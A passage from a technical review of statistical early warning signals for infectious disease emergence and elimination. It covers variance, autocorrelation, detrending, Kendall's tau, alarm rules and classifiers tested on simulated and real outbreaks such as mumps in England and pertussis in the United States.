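A shrinking |λ| raises the variance, as textbook accounts of critical slowing down hold, but the formula shows that a shrinking Q can counteract this. For an endemic SIS disease without imports, |λ| is γ(R0 − 1) and Q is 2γ(1 − 1/R0), so the variance of z is 1/R0. Southall and colleagues reach the same result in their 2021 review, up to a scaling by N. If control measures bring R0 down from 2 to 1.1, deviations fade ten times more slowly, but far fewer infections and recoveries occur to cause them, so the variance less than doubles.

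The coefficient of variation does much better in this setting. In a population of 50,000 it rises from 0.6 to 4.7 per cent, because the mean falls from 25,000 infected people to about 4,500 while the standard deviation increases slightly.

The expansion treats the number of infected people as a continuous quantity with a normal distribution, so it needs a large population and a count well above zero. It cannot describe a chain of infections that dies out by chance. A disease that has yet to emerge does not meet these conditions. With one import every ten weeks, infections lasting one week and an R0 of 0.9, the mean number of infected people is 1 and the standard deviation is 3.2. A normal distribution with these values has 38 per cent of its area below zero. In the birth–death–immigration process, nobody is infected 77 per cent of the time, and infections occur in occasional clusters.

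For emerging diseases, the conventional theory gets the shape of the distribution wrong but the variance and autocorrelation right, so Brett and colleagues are only partly right to conclude that it is invalid. When few people are infected, λ becomes −γ(1 − R0) and Q becomes 2γφ, which gives exactly the variance and autocorrelation of the birth–death–immigration process. The main difficulty is that a series of zeros with a few clusters gives very noisy estimates of both.

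Right at the threshold the linear equation fails for another reason. As Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026), in *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions*, point out, the pull back towards the steady state vanishes there and the neglected nonlinear terms take over. (They also show that variance can grow in an SIR model that is not near any bifurcation.)

### Measles-like diseases near elimination

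In the SIR model, the susceptible share fluctuates as well. A large outbreak depletes the pool of susceptible people and cases fall, then births slowly refill the pool and cases rise again. Above the threshold, disturbances therefore fade in shrinking waves, while chance variation in individual infections keeps setting off new waves.

O'Regan and Drake found that the variance of these fluctuations falls as vaccination brings a disease towards elimination, the opposite of the textbook pattern. Without imports, and leaving out a very small term, their formula for the variance of the number infected reduces to

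(N/R0) × [1 − 1/(R0(1 − p))]

where p is the vaccinated share of newborns. This shrinks to zero as R0(1 − p) approaches 1.

With the values O'Regan and Drake used for elimination (5 million people, an R0 of 17 and infections that last 22 days), the model without imports has an average of about 5,700 infected people before vaccination, with a standard deviation of 530. At 80 per cent coverage, the average is 850 and the standard deviation is 460. Waves caused by a disturbance then take 29 years to shrink by a factor of e, compared with six before vaccination. This slower fading enlarges the fluctuations, but having fewer cases weakens the noise by enough to outweigh it, so the standard deviation falls. The coefficient of variation still rises, from 9 to 54 per cent, because the mean falls by a larger proportion.

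The autocorrelation also rises, as much because the epidemic waves become less frequent as because of critical slowing down. O'Regan and Drake measured it at a lag of one year. Before vaccination, the waves come about every 2.7 years, so the count tends to be below average a year after a peak. At 80 per cent coverage, they come about every seven years, so counts a year apart are similar.

With imported cases, the autocorrelation falls again just before the threshold. Imports make little difference far above the threshold, but close to it they change how disturbances fade, from oscillations to a decline without oscillation. As this change approaches, the oscillations die away faster, so the count is less correlated with its past values. A health ministry that expected the autocorrelation to peak at elimination would see it fall sooner.

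Before emergence, O'Regan and Drake's SIR formulas show variance and autocorrelation rising as the threshold approaches, as standard theory predicts. The coefficient of variation falls slightly instead of staying flat. One reason is that imports in their model are infections of susceptible residents, so they become more frequent as the susceptible share grows.

### From autocorrelation to distance

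The rate at which a disturbance fades reaches zero at the epidemic threshold, so it can measure the distance to the threshold. A model's eigenvalues are the rates at which its independent patterns of disturbance fade. In *Estimating the distance to an epidemic threshold*, O'Dea and colleagues define the distance as the size of the eigenvalue that crosses zero at the threshold, which they call the informative eigenvalue.

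The informative recovery rate, that of the number infected, need not be the slowest in the system, although general accounts of slowing down usually focus on the slowest. In the SIR model below the threshold, disturbances in the number infected fade at a rate of (γ + μ)(1 − R_eff). Disturbances in the number susceptible fade at about μ, because only births and deaths correct them. With a 22-day infection, μ at 2 per cent a year and an R_eff of 0.9, the first rate is 1.7 a year and the second is 0.02. The rate for the number infected becomes the slower of the two only when R_eff passes 0.9988.

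Tracking the number of susceptible people would thus measure population turnover, regardless of R_eff. O'Dea and colleagues conclude that observers should track the number infected instead, which is convenient because surveillance comes much closer to recording infections than susceptibility.

The method estimates the distance to the threshold from the autocorrelation of the series, computed at many lags. It fits two curves to the autocorrelation, an exponential decline and a declining wave, and keeps the one that fits better after a penalty for extra parameters. If that is the exponential decline, the distance is its rate, g. If it is the wave, the distance is √(g² + ω²), where g is the wave's rate of decline and ω is its frequency. If neither curve fits well enough, the method gives no estimate.

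They tested it on simulated populations of 10 million, with 100 series for each value of R0. Each series had 1,040 weekly observations, or 20 years of data. Estimates from the number infected were close to the true distance on both sides of the threshold. Estimates from the number susceptible were reliable only above the threshold, where both numbers usually move in waves of the same length that fade at the same rate.

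The estimates depended on the timing of observations. At an R0 of 2, the waves were about 11 years long, and 1,000 daily observations, which cover less than three years, gave poor estimates. At an R0 of 16, the waves lasted about three years, and yearly observations gave no estimates. At an R0 of 0.9, the autocorrelation took about 23 weeks to fall by a factor of e, and the method gave no estimates once observations were more than four weeks apart. A series should therefore last much longer than the decay or the wave, with gaps much shorter than either. When O'Dea and colleagues replaced the number infected with case reports, or reduced the share of cases reported, the method failed to return an estimate more often, but its estimates were about as accurate.

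Twenty years is a long time to collect data for one estimate, but a shorter record makes the estimate much less precise. For a one-week infection with an R0 of 0.9, the expected autocorrelation is 0.90. Under a standard large-sample formula for the error of an autocorrelation, twenty years of weekly counts give a 95 per cent confidence interval for R0 of about 0.87 to 0.93, while two years give about 0.80 to 0.99. The formula assumes better-behaved data than a series of sporadic clusters.

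The distance to the threshold is also a rate, so converting it into R_eff requires the infectious period. If disturbances fade with a decay time of five weeks, R_eff is 0.8 for an infection that lasts one week and 0.6 for one that lasts two. For a new disease whose infectious period is poorly known, a shrinking distance still indicates that the threshold is getting closer, but an R_eff calculated from it is unreliable.

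### People infected now and newly reported cases

Nearly all of this theory concerns prevalence, the number of people infected at a given moment. Health agencies usually record incidence, the number of new cases in a day, week or month. *Prospects for detecting early warning signals in discrete event sequence data* (Southall, Tildesley and Dyson, 2020) shows that the two can move in opposite directions.

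Their argument starts from the fact that new cases are counts of separate events. If infections occur at rate Λ, the number in a short interval Δt roughly follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, ΛΔt. The variance of new cases should therefore fall before elimination, as cases become fewer, and rise before emergence. The coefficient of variation, 1/√(ΛΔt), should do the opposite.

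In one example from Southall and colleagues, social distancing drives an SIS disease with a five-day infectious period to elimination in a population of 10,000. R0 starts at 5, where the steady-state formulas give 8,000 people infected, with a variance of 2,000, and about 1,600 new cases a day, with a variance of about the same size. By the time R0 has fallen to 1.25, the variance of the number infected has risen to 8,000, while that of daily new cases has dropped to about 400. In their 500 simulations of this scenario, variance also rose for prevalence and fell for incidence. An analyst who had only case reports and expected variance to rise before elimination would conclude that elimination was getting further away.

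Before emergence both variances rise, which Southall and colleagues put down to the counting of events and not to slowing down. That is too strong. The Poisson argument treats the infection rate as a smooth curve, but the rate depends on how many people happen to be infected, and long chains make that number swing. O’Dea and Drake give exact results for counts of recoveries, their stand-in for case reports, in the birth–death–immigration process. Rearranged, their formula for the index of dispersion with full reporting over periods of length T is

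1 + [2R0/(1 − R0)²] × [1 − (1 − e^(−x))/x], with x = γ(1 − R0)T

A Poisson count would have an index of 1. For one-week infections and weekly reports, the index is 1.9 at an R0 of 0.5 and 9.7 at 0.9, almost the same as for prevalence. For daily reports, it is 1.1 and 2.3 at the same R0 values. The Poisson approximation is therefore reasonable for reporting intervals much shorter than an infection, such as the daily counts in the simulations by Southall and colleagues, but it becomes less accurate near the threshold. In weekly reports of a short infection, most of the variance close to the threshold comes from long chains of transmission.

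For elimination, Southall and colleagues propose estimating the underlying infection rate Λ from case counts and tracking its variance instead. In their theory, this variance rises towards the threshold, as the variance of prevalence does. They estimated Λ by averaging new cases over a moving 30-day window. The variance of this estimate rose before elimination but misrepresented the earlier part of the series, because R0 changed too much within each window. When vaccination caused the elimination, the variance of the true rate fell over most of the approach and rose only slightly just before the threshold, so even a perfect estimate of Λ would have given little warning.

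The decay time is easier to carry over from the number infected to case reports, at least before emergence. O'Dea and Drake show that the autocorrelation of both decays with increasing lag at the rate γ(1 − R0), whatever constant share of cases doctors report. The autocorrelation of case reports at any single lag does depend on that share, because incomplete reporting adds noise that is uncorrelated over time. An analyst with case reports therefore does better to fit the whole decay, as O'Dea and colleagues did to estimate the distance to the threshold, than to track the correlation between one week and the next.

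## Computing the indicators from case reports, and tests on simulated epidemics

In most tests of the indicators, researchers add up case reports by week or month, remove the slow trend in the counts, compute an indicator over a moving window, and measure how steadily it rises or falls. To raise an alarm, they also need a rule for how large the change must be. The choices made at each step can create or hide a signal.

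### Grouping the case reports

The length of the reporting period matters because short periods contain few cases and long ones leave few data points. In their 2018 paper, Brett and colleagues simulated a disease whose R0 rises from 0 to 1 over 20 years and compared weekly with monthly reports. Autocorrelation and related indicators did worst when infections lasted a month and the reports were weekly. Brett and colleagues suspect this is because an infected person and the people they infect then seldom appear in neighbouring reports. They advise using periods longer than the serial interval (the time between symptoms starting in one person and in someone they infect), even though this leaves fewer data points.

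For week-long infections and weekly reports, the mean and the variance still separated emerging from stable series almost perfectly when doctors reported only 5 per cent of cases, but the AUC of autocorrelation fell from 1.00 to 0.83.

The indicators performed much worse when reporting was clumped. In the most extreme scenario, ten true cases led to one report on average, but 95 per cent of the time they led to none, and occasionally to a great many. Every indicator performed poorly on monthly totals of these data. Brett and colleagues think real reporting is unlikely to be this erratic. But their AUC values are also inflated because the stable series had no transmission at all, which made them easy to tell apart from the emerging ones.

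Grouping can also change whether an indicator rises or falls. When Brett and colleagues regrouped weekly measles reports from California into two-week and four-week totals, both the size and the trend of the variance changed.

### Removing the trend

A rising average can look like critical slowing down. The series 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 has no random fluctuation, yet its variance is 2.9 and its autocorrelation at a lag of one step is 0.5. Researchers therefore subtract an estimate of the trend and compute the indicators from the remainder.

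The trend is usually estimated with a Gaussian smoother, a weighted average of nearby counts in which the weights fall off in a bell curve. The width of the curve is hard to choose. When O'Regan and Drake applied the smoother to an SIS disease approaching elimination, a narrow curve made the average follow the data so closely that subtracting it removed the slow fluctuations they were looking for. A wide curve preserved those fluctuations, but the average missed the rapid fall in cases over the last ten years, and the leftover trend made the indicators shoot up. Subtracting the course predicted by their own model mostly worked better before emergence, but a health agency has no such model.

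In *The problem of detrending when analysing potential indicators of disease elimination*, Gama Dessavre, Southall and colleagues (2019) suggest using the average of several similar populations as the trend. In their simulations, averaging even a few runs of the same process worked well. Southall and colleagues point out in their review that using this method on real districts assumes that the districts behave alike.

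Many studies also smooth with counts from both sides of each date, which is impossible in real time because the later counts do not exist yet. Arnold and Ferrari (2025), in *Diagnostic Uncertainty Limits the Potential of Early Warning Signals*, instead subtract the average of the preceding year. An agency could do this in real time, but the average lags behind any trend. If cases rise by exactly one a month, the latest count is always 5.5 above the average of the last 12 months. Arnold and Ferrari's variance formula averages the squares of these gaps, so the trend alone adds about 30 to the variance.

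### An indicator in a moving window

Suppose a district reports the following numbers of cases over 12 months:

3, 1, 4, 6, 3, 1, 2, 5, 11, 9, 6, 3

The simplest way to remove the trend is to subtract each window's average. The first six months average 3 cases, so the deviations are 0, −2, 1, 3, 0 and −2. Their squares sum to 18, and dividing by six gives a variance of 3. The last six months average 6 cases, with deviations of −4, −1, 5, 3, 0 and −3. Their squares sum to 60, so the variance is 10.

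The variance more than triples, but six months is very little data. Even if the counts were independent and normally distributed with constant variance, an increase this large would occur in the second window about one time in ten.

Moving the window forward one month at a time gives seven variances: 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 10.9, 13.5, 12.6 and 10.0. The jump at the fourth value comes from the month with 11 cases, which stays in every later window. If there had been 5 cases that month, the fourth variance would have been 3.2.

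A longer window reduces this kind of noise, but it also includes older data that dilute a recent change. O'Regan and Drake used windows half as long as the whole series. *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* uses a window in which an observation's weight halves about every three years, so the weighted average age of the data is more than four years.

### Measuring the trend with Kendall's tau

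Kendall's tau measures how steadily a series rises. It is the number of pairs of values in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, all divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for a series that always falls to 1 for one that always rises. The seven variances form 21 pairs. The later value is higher in 15 and lower in 6, so tau is (15 − 6)/21 = 0.43.

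Values from overlapping windows are not independent, so chance can easily produce a long rise or fall. Chen, Ghadami and Epureanu (2020), in *Practical Guide of Using Kendall's τ*, simulated 400 series from an ecological model in which nothing was changing. A tau at the 90th percentile when each window covered 5 per cent of the series was only at the 60th percentile when each window covered 50 per cent.

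For n independent values without a trend, the variance of tau is

2(2n + 5)/[9n(n − 1)]

With 101 values, this gives a standard deviation of 0.07. But variances from 100-month windows sliding along a 200-month record are correlated, even if the monthly counts are independent and their distribution doesn't change. Chen and colleagues recommend a modified Mann–Kendall test, which enlarges the variance of tau to allow for this correlation. For these 101 variances, its formula gives a standard deviation of roughly 0.4. A tau of 0.3 would be very strong evidence of a trend if the values were independent, but it is unremarkable for these variances.

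A short record can also hide a real trend. Chen and colleagues simulated the approach to a tipping point with 20,000 observations per series, then thinned and detrended the data. With 2,000 observations, tau was still mostly positive. With 200 or fewer, it was negative about as often as positive. Their model is not an epidemic, so these numbers do not apply directly, but 20 years of monthly case reports contain only 240 observations.

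Tau also depends on where the series starts and ends. An indicator that stays flat for 15 years and climbs in the last two may have a modest tau, and one that rises quickly and then drifts down may have a tau near zero. In most simulation studies, the series ends exactly at the threshold. Southall and colleagues consider it an open question how to choose the period in real time, when nobody knows the date of the threshold.

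### Alarm rules

One way to set an alarm is to use artificial series to estimate how often a disease that is not changing would produce a tau as high as the observed one. Shuffling the observed counts is a poor way to make these series, because it destroys the autocorrelation that any infectious disease has and so makes the real series look unusual by comparison. Generating them from a fitted statistical model with the right autocorrelation avoids this. A p-value of 0.1 per cent from such a test means only that a stable process of the fitted kind would rarely produce such a trend. As Chen and colleagues stress, it does not mean that a transition is 99.9 per cent likely.

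Other rules use the indicator's value instead of its trend. Southall and colleagues describe one from ecology that raises an alarm when an indicator exceeds its long-run average by two long-run standard deviations. In 2021, they noted that nobody had formally validated it on simulated infectious diseases.

An agency that checks an indicator every month has many chances to raise a false alarm. If the indicator exceeds its limit by chance in 5 per cent of months, and the months are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in five years is 95 per cent. Requiring two consecutive months above the limit reduces this to about 13 per cent. In practice the reduction is smaller, because overlapping windows make a high value more likely to be followed by another.

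Arnold and Ferrari's rule has two settings. A month is flagged if the indicator exceeds a chosen percentile of all its earlier values, and the alarm sounds after a chosen number of flagged months in a row. They tried percentiles from 50 to 99 and runs of 2 to 30 months. (Other researchers combine several indicators into one score, with weights learned from simulated epidemics.)

### The first tests: elimination easy, emergence hard

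In simulations, researchers know when the threshold is crossed, so they can count hits and false alarms. For each model, O'Regan and Drake compared Kendall's tau between 500 runs that approached the threshold and 500 that did not.

Most indicators detected elimination easily, with AUC values close to 1 in both the SIS and SIR models. The main exception was the variance in the SIR model when vaccination rose fast enough to reach the threshold in about 28 years instead of 470. The coefficient of variation may have performed well partly because cases were falling, since O'Regan and Drake computed it from the raw counts.

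Before emergence, AUC values were barely above 0.5. The variance rose slightly, and the other indicators showed no clear trend. O'Regan and Drake cite bifurcation delay as one reason, since they used only data from before the threshold.

In the SIR runs, however, R_eff rose only from 0.68 to about 0.71 over the ten years tested, because population immunity lags far behind the vaccination of newborns. In the birth–death–immigration process, such a change raises the index of dispersion from 3.1 to 3.4, a difference too small for any indicator to detect reliably in ten years of sporadic cases. The SIS runs did approach the threshold, but each provided only 30 yearly observations of a disease whose infections last ten years. The low AUC values are therefore weak evidence about how detectable emergence is in general.

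### Five models of returning measles

*Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems* dates the threshold by R_eff itself, and tests whether the signal survives in more realistic populations. Its five models share a measles-like disease with an R0 of about 10, populations of about a million, and the same fall in vaccine uptake, from 92 to 70 per cent of newborns over 15 years. All use the SEIR scheme, which adds to the SIR model a stage for people who are infected but not yet infectious. They differ in who meets whom:

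| Model | Contacts | R_eff at the start | Years until R_eff reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple SEIR | Everyone mixes equally | 0.79 | 15.6 |
| Seasonal SEIR | Equal mixing, more transmission in school terms | 0.78 | 14.2 |
| Age-structured SEIR | Mixing depends on age | 0.75 | 12.3 |
| Mplex | A network of households, schools and the wider community | 0.81 | 13.6 |
| FRED | Simulated individuals in the county around Pittsburgh, who visit homes, schools and workplaces | 0.89 | 9.6 |

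The values in the table are estimates from fitting a simple transmission model to 100 runs of each. For the simple SEIR model, the exact date is also known, and the estimate was within four months of it. The same fall in vaccination led to threshold dates six years apart, so vaccination records alone would predict the date poorly.

Autocorrelation rose before the threshold in all five models. It stayed below 1, the value the simplest theory predicts, partly because infections reduced the number of susceptible people and partly because R_eff changed too fast for case numbers to adjust.

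To calculate the AUC, the researchers compared each indicator's value on a given date with its values in the five years before uptake began to fall. One year before the threshold, the AUC was between 0.75 and 0.83 for the mean and the variance, and between 0.67 and 0.81 for autocorrelation and the index of dispersion. Skewness, kurtosis (a measure of how extreme the outlying counts are) and the coefficient of variation rose in some models and fell in others, so they are useful only if one knows which model resembles the real population.

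An AUC of 0.8 is well above chance but still allows many errors. If the scores of both groups followed normal distributions with equal spread, an alarm with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect only about a third of the series approaching the threshold. The warnings were also short compared with the 10 to 16 years of decline. Southall and colleagues report that the variance and autocorrelation in these simulations became predictive only about two years before the threshold.

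The plain average number of cases did as well as anything else tested, partly because every case in the simulations was reported and the rate of imports was almost constant. The models also gave every newborn the same chance of vaccination, which leaves out the clustering of unvaccinated people.

### Measles in four cities in Niger

Tredennick and colleagues fitted a seasonal SEIR model to weekly measles reports from 1995 to 2005 in the cities of Agadez, Maradi, Niamey and Zinder, whose average populations ranged from about 150,000 to 750,000. The fitted models predicted the next week's cases fairly well, explaining from 55 per cent (Agadez) to 89 per cent (Maradi) of the variation. The team then used the models to simulate two situations, 500 times for each city and setting.

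The first situation was re-emergence after a large outbreak. Each simulation started with few susceptible people, and births gradually raised their number until R_eff reached 1. Tredennick and colleagues split this period in half and compared the indicators in the first half, far from the threshold, with those in the second half, close to it. The mean, the variance, the index of dispersion, the autocovariance (autocorrelation before division by the variance) and the autocorrelation all distinguished the two halves well, often with AUC values near 1.

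In the second situation, vaccination rose from 70 per cent towards 100 per cent until it passed the level needed for elimination. Only the mean, the variance and the autocovariance were reliable indicators, and all three fell, while autocorrelation performed poorly. The three reliable indicators detected the approach to elimination less well than the approach to re-emergence, particularly in the smaller cities and when vaccination rose quickly.

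This is the reverse of the 2013 result, but the two studies' tests were very different. R_eff hardly rose in O'Regan and Drake's SIR runs, whereas in the Niger simulations it climbed to 1, in some cases from almost zero. Tredennick and colleagues also compared the indicators' values in two fixed windows instead of looking for a steady trend. They did not remove the trend within each window, so the growth in cases itself helped to distinguish the two windows. Their second window ran to the end of the year in which R_eff reached 1, so it may include some months above the threshold.

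The elimination task, by contrast, was harder than in O'Regan and Drake's 2013 study, which simulated 5 million people without seasonality and followed gradual changes over decades or centuries. The cities in Niger are much smaller and have large, irregular epidemics separated by years with few cases, so the variance in a window depends heavily on whether it contains an epidemic. Tredennick and colleagues conclude that interpreting the indicators before elimination requires a model with seasonality, local extinction and epidemic cycles. So neither study shows that emergence or elimination is inherently easier to detect.

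Re-emergence was also harder to detect when the preceding outbreak had left more people susceptible, because R_eff then reached the threshold of 1 sooner and the windows were shorter. Suppose 5 per cent of the population is born each year, 70 per cent of newborns are vaccinated and R0 is 12. R_eff takes about six and a half years to reach 1 if nobody is susceptible at the start, but only about three and a half years if R_eff starts at 0.5.

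Depletion this deep was common only in Niamey. AUC values were already low in most cities when the simulations started with half the fitted number of susceptible people. In Tredennick and colleagues' simulations, every large outbreak in Niamey pushed the number below that level, but only 26 per cent did in Zinder, 21 per cent in Maradi and 0.9 per cent in Agadez. The AUC values near 1 therefore apply mainly to Niamey.

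### Seasonal transmission

Many diseases spread more easily in some months than in others, so R_eff can approach the threshold and retreat every year. Miller, O'Dea and colleagues (2017), in *Forecasting infectious disease emergence subject to seasonal forcing*, tested whether this yearly cycle masks a slow approach to the threshold. They simulated an SIR disease in a population of 200,000, with an average R0 that stayed at 0.56 for several years and then rose to 1 over five years. They added a yearly cycle at 50 strengths, with 250 runs of each. In the strongest cycle, R0 swung between 0 and 1.12 while its yearly average stayed at 0.56.

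Seasonality had a surprisingly small effect. Without it, the best indicators had AUC values above 0.85. The strongest seasonal cycle lowered the AUC by 0.05 for the mean, 0.06 for the autocovariance and 0.07 for the variance. Results were similar when transmission followed school terms or other seasonal patterns.

Miller and colleagues also tried two indicators based on wavelets, which separate a series into fast and slow fluctuations and show how the strength of each changes over time. One measured the variance within a chosen range of periods, and its AUC fell by only 0.02 under the strongest seasonal cycle. They had picked the range that gave good AUC values in the simulations, so this indicator would probably do somewhat worse on new data. The other measured whether slow fluctuations were becoming dominant. Its AUC fell from 0.72 to 0.35, so in strongly seasonal data it was wrong more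 often than right.

In Miller and colleagues' simulations, removing the seasonal pattern first often made no difference or made the indicators worse. The disease was below the threshold for most of the time and caused only small, scattered outbreaks, so there was often no regular yearly pattern to remove, and subtracting one created artificial fluctuations. Delecroix and colleagues, by contrast, call detrending essential for seasonal data and ask for records much longer than one cycle. That advice makes sense for an endemic disease that peaks every winter.

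### Imperfect diagnostic tests

A case report also depends on a diagnosis. Measles, rubella, parvovirus and dengue all cause a fever and a rash. If the diagnostic test is imperfect, some patients with the other three illnesses enter the record as measles cases, and some measles patients are missing from it.

Arnold and Ferrari simulated measles in a population of 500,000. They produced 100 series in which falling vaccination raised R_eff to 1 and 100 in which R_eff stayed below 1. They added patients with other rashes, either at a steady average rate with random daily variation or in epidemics produced by a rubella-like SEIR model. On average, there were either as many of these patients as measles patients or seven times as many. All patients then took a test, and Arnold and Ferrari computed the indicators from the monthly number of positive results.

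They scored each indicator by the distance of its AUC from 0.5, so 0 means chance and 0.5 means perfect separation. The table compares a perfect test with one that correctly identifies 90 per cent of measles patients and 90 per cent of the others:

| Indicator | Perfect test | 90% test, steady illness, equal numbers | 90% test, steady illness, sevenfold | 90% test, rubella-like epidemics, equal numbers | 90% test, rubella-like epidemics, sevenfold |
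|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocovariance | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Variance | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Mean | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Index of dispersion | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Autocorrelation | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

When the other illnesses were steady, the imperfect test did not visibly lower the scores. Some were slightly higher than with a perfect test, but differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance with 100 series of each kind. With large rubella-like epidemics, every indicator was close to useless.

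If there are seven other patients for each measles patient, a test with 90 per cent sensitivity and specificity produces 0.7 false positives for every 0.9 true ones. A steady stream of false positives raises the average and adds some random noise, but it does not produce the warning signs of an approaching threshold. Rubella epidemics make the number of false positives rise and fall over months, which adds variance and autocorrelation unrelated to measles. These swings hide the much smaller changes in measles.

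Even with a perfect test, the indicators were only moderately accurate. Arnold and Ferrari searched for the percentile and the number of consecutive months that gave each indicator the highest accuracy, defined as the average of sensitivity and specificity. The mean and the variance reached 0.72, the autocovariance 0.70 and the autocorrelation 0.62. An accuracy of 0.72 could mean detecting 72 per cent of the approaching series while raising false alarms in 28 per cent of the others. They chose the settings on the same simulations they used to measure accuracy, so accuracy would probably be lower on a new set of epidemics.

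When rubella-like epidemics were as common as measles, alarms based on the autocovariance tended to come later with a 90 per cent test than with a perfect one, and there were more false alarms. When the other patients outnumbered measles patients seven to one, the rule seldom raised an alarm, whether or not measles was approaching the threshold.

Whether a cheaper, less accurate test is good enough therefore depends on what else is circulating. Arnold and Ferrari cite estimates that measles is about 20 times as common as rubella in the Democratic Republic of Congo, while rubella is about nine times as common as measles in Guinea-Bissau. They argue that a less accurate test could be worthwhile in the Democratic Republic of Congo if its lower cost allowed health workers to test more patients. In Guinea-Bissau, rubella outbreaks could produce enough false positives to hide an approaching measles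 outbreak.

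## Classifiers trained on simulated epidemics

An analyst who combines several indicators must choose how much weight to give each and how high the total must be to raise an alarm. Too few real outbreaks are well documented to learn these choices from them. Records of diseases that never took off are also scarce, because data collection on harmless diseases tends to stop early, as Gao, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) point out in *Early detection of disease outbreaks and non-outbreaks using incidence data*. Several teams have therefore simulated thousands of epidemics, trained a classifier to separate those approaching the epidemic threshold from the rest, and applied it unchanged to real case reports.

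### Brett and Rohani's risk score

Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, generated 10,000 series with an SEIR model. They based the timing of infection on mumps. On average, a person became infectious 13 days after infection and stayed infectious for six days. Population size, import rate, reporting probability and starting R0 varied between series. In half of them, R0 wandered at random for ten years but ended exactly at 1. In the other half, it fluctuated around its starting value and never reached 1. Brett and Rohani then converted the simulated cases into weekly reports with random reporting errors.

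Brett and Rohani grouped these reports into four-week totals and computed eight indicators: autocorrelation at lags of one and two periods, the mean, the standard deviation, the index of dispersion, the coefficient of variation, kurtosis and skewness. Older data counted for less, with the weight halving every three years. The risk score combines the indicators θ₁ to θ₈ into a number between 0 and 1:

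D = 1/[1 + exp(−w₀ − w₁θ₁ − … − w₈θ₈)]

Logistic regression chooses the weights w so that D tends to be high in the approaching series and low in the others. A penalty on large weights guards against overfitting. The alarm sounds when D exceeds a limit. Brett and Rohani chose the limit that minimized the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate.

The score uses the current values of the indicators, not their trends. A disease that had stayed just below the threshold for decades would therefore probably score high.

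The cross-validated AUC on simulated data was only 0.68. This low value is less concerning because the fit weighted every point in the ten years equally, including early ones when R0 could still be far below 1.

### How weak indicators combine

Skewness, kurtosis and the coefficient of variation received most of the weight, and a score trained on these three alone did almost as well as the full score. Yet kurtosis and the coefficient of variation, which both received negative weights, were the two worst indicators on their own.

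The birth–death–immigration process suggests why this works. There the coefficient of variation reflects imports but not R0, which makes it useless alone, but it can help to correct skewness, which reflects both. The table uses one-week infections and an illustrative score (not the fitted one) equal to skewness, minus the coefficient of variation, minus a tenth of the excess kurtosis:

| Imports a week | R0 | Skewness | Coefficient of variation | Excess kurtosis | Illustrative score |
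|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.25 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 5.41 | 0.36 |

Skewness alone ranks the disease with one import a week and an R0 of 0.5 above the one with four imports a week and an R0 of 0.9. The combined score ranks both diseases with an R0 of 0.9 highest. With one import every four weeks, however, this particular score would fall as R0 rises.

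All three indicators also stay the same if every count is multiplied by a constant, so the score hardly depends on population size and is the same for case counts as for cases per head.

### Mumps in England

England began vaccinating infants against mumps in 1988, and cases fell rapidly. Outbreaks occurred across the country in 2004 and 2005, mainly among people of university age. When Brett and Rohani applied the score to laboratory-confirmed cases, the national score passed the limit around 2000, about four years before the outbreaks.

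That four-year lead time is measured to onset. Brett and Rohani did not estimate when R_eff passed 1, so part of it may be bifurcation delay.

They also computed the score for 157 local authorities. An average of 4.6 were above the limit each week before 2000, and 23 were above it at the start of 2004. Most authorities flagged before 2004 went on to have large outbreaks, defined as more than 92 cases. But 85 per cent of all authorities were still below the limit at the start of 2004, when outbreaks were about to begin nationwide.

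In years without a large outbreak, the classifier also falsely flagged an average of 4.6 authorities a week, or about 240 weekly alerts a year. Brett and Rohani concede that so many alerts could wear users out. A higher alert threshold removed most of the false alarms but shortened the warning.

Among authorities with large outbreaks, the score at the start of 2004 was unrelated to the eventual number of cases, but those with more cases tended to cross the limit earlier (a rank correlation of −0.66). Brett and Rohani suggest that this is because places with more susceptible people have more infections introduced from elsewhere, and so more evidence of how far each one spreads.

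For mumps, combining the indicators added only a little. Autocorrelation and the index of dispersion, each used alone, came close to the full score.

### Whooping cough in the United States

Whooping cough (pertussis) reached a low in most US states in the mid-1970s and then returned at very different times across states. Brett and Rohani fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each state's monthly incidence from 1980 to 2000. Incidence rose significantly in 37 states, counting Washington, DC, and did not in 12. They then tested how early the score could separate the two groups.

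From 1990, nearly all the resurgent states were above the limit, but so were 30 to 50 per cent of the other states. The AUC passed 0.8 around 1992 and levelled off at about 0.9 in the mid-1990s.

Brett and Rohani attribute some of the false alarms, such as those in Delaware and Oklahoma, to isolated outbreaks in under-vaccinated communities. In Wyoming, the score may have detected a late resurgence that the regression missed. The limit may also have been too low for the United States, because Brett and Rohani based the simulated populations on England.

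The false alarms look tolerable mainly because three quarters of the states were resurgent. If only five of the 49 states had been resurgent, the same detection and false-alarm rates would have produced about five correct alarms and 13 to 22 false ones.

Mean incidence alone separated the states less well than the combined score. In the five measles models in *Detecting critical slowing down in high-dimensional epidemiological systems*, however, the mean did as well as any other indicator, probably because that study compared each population with its own past. Across states, a high mean may only reflect more imports or better reporting.

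The regression line itself, fitted only to the data available at each date, is a harder benchmark. The score did about as well as the regression until the mid-1990s, after which the regression did better. The comparison favours the regression because regression on the full record had defined the right answers. The test counted a state as resurgent if reported incidence rose between 1980 and 2000, whether or not R_eff passed 1, so by 1992 the score was partly detecting a rise already under way.

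### Plague and dengue

The 2017 plague outbreak in Madagascar developed over weeks instead of years. The score calculated from daily reports of bubonic plague passed the limit 27 days after the first reported case, about 30 days before the outbreak took off in late September. It did so even though the classifier was trained on four-week totals from ten-year series. However, Brett and Rohani tested no plague season that stayed small, so we can't tell how often the score would have given a false alarm.

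Dengue in Puerto Rico offers a tougher test, because the records of its four virus types (serotypes) include small outbreaks, large outbreaks and years without cases:

| Serotype | Alarm before a sizeable outbreak | Other alarms |
|---|---|---|
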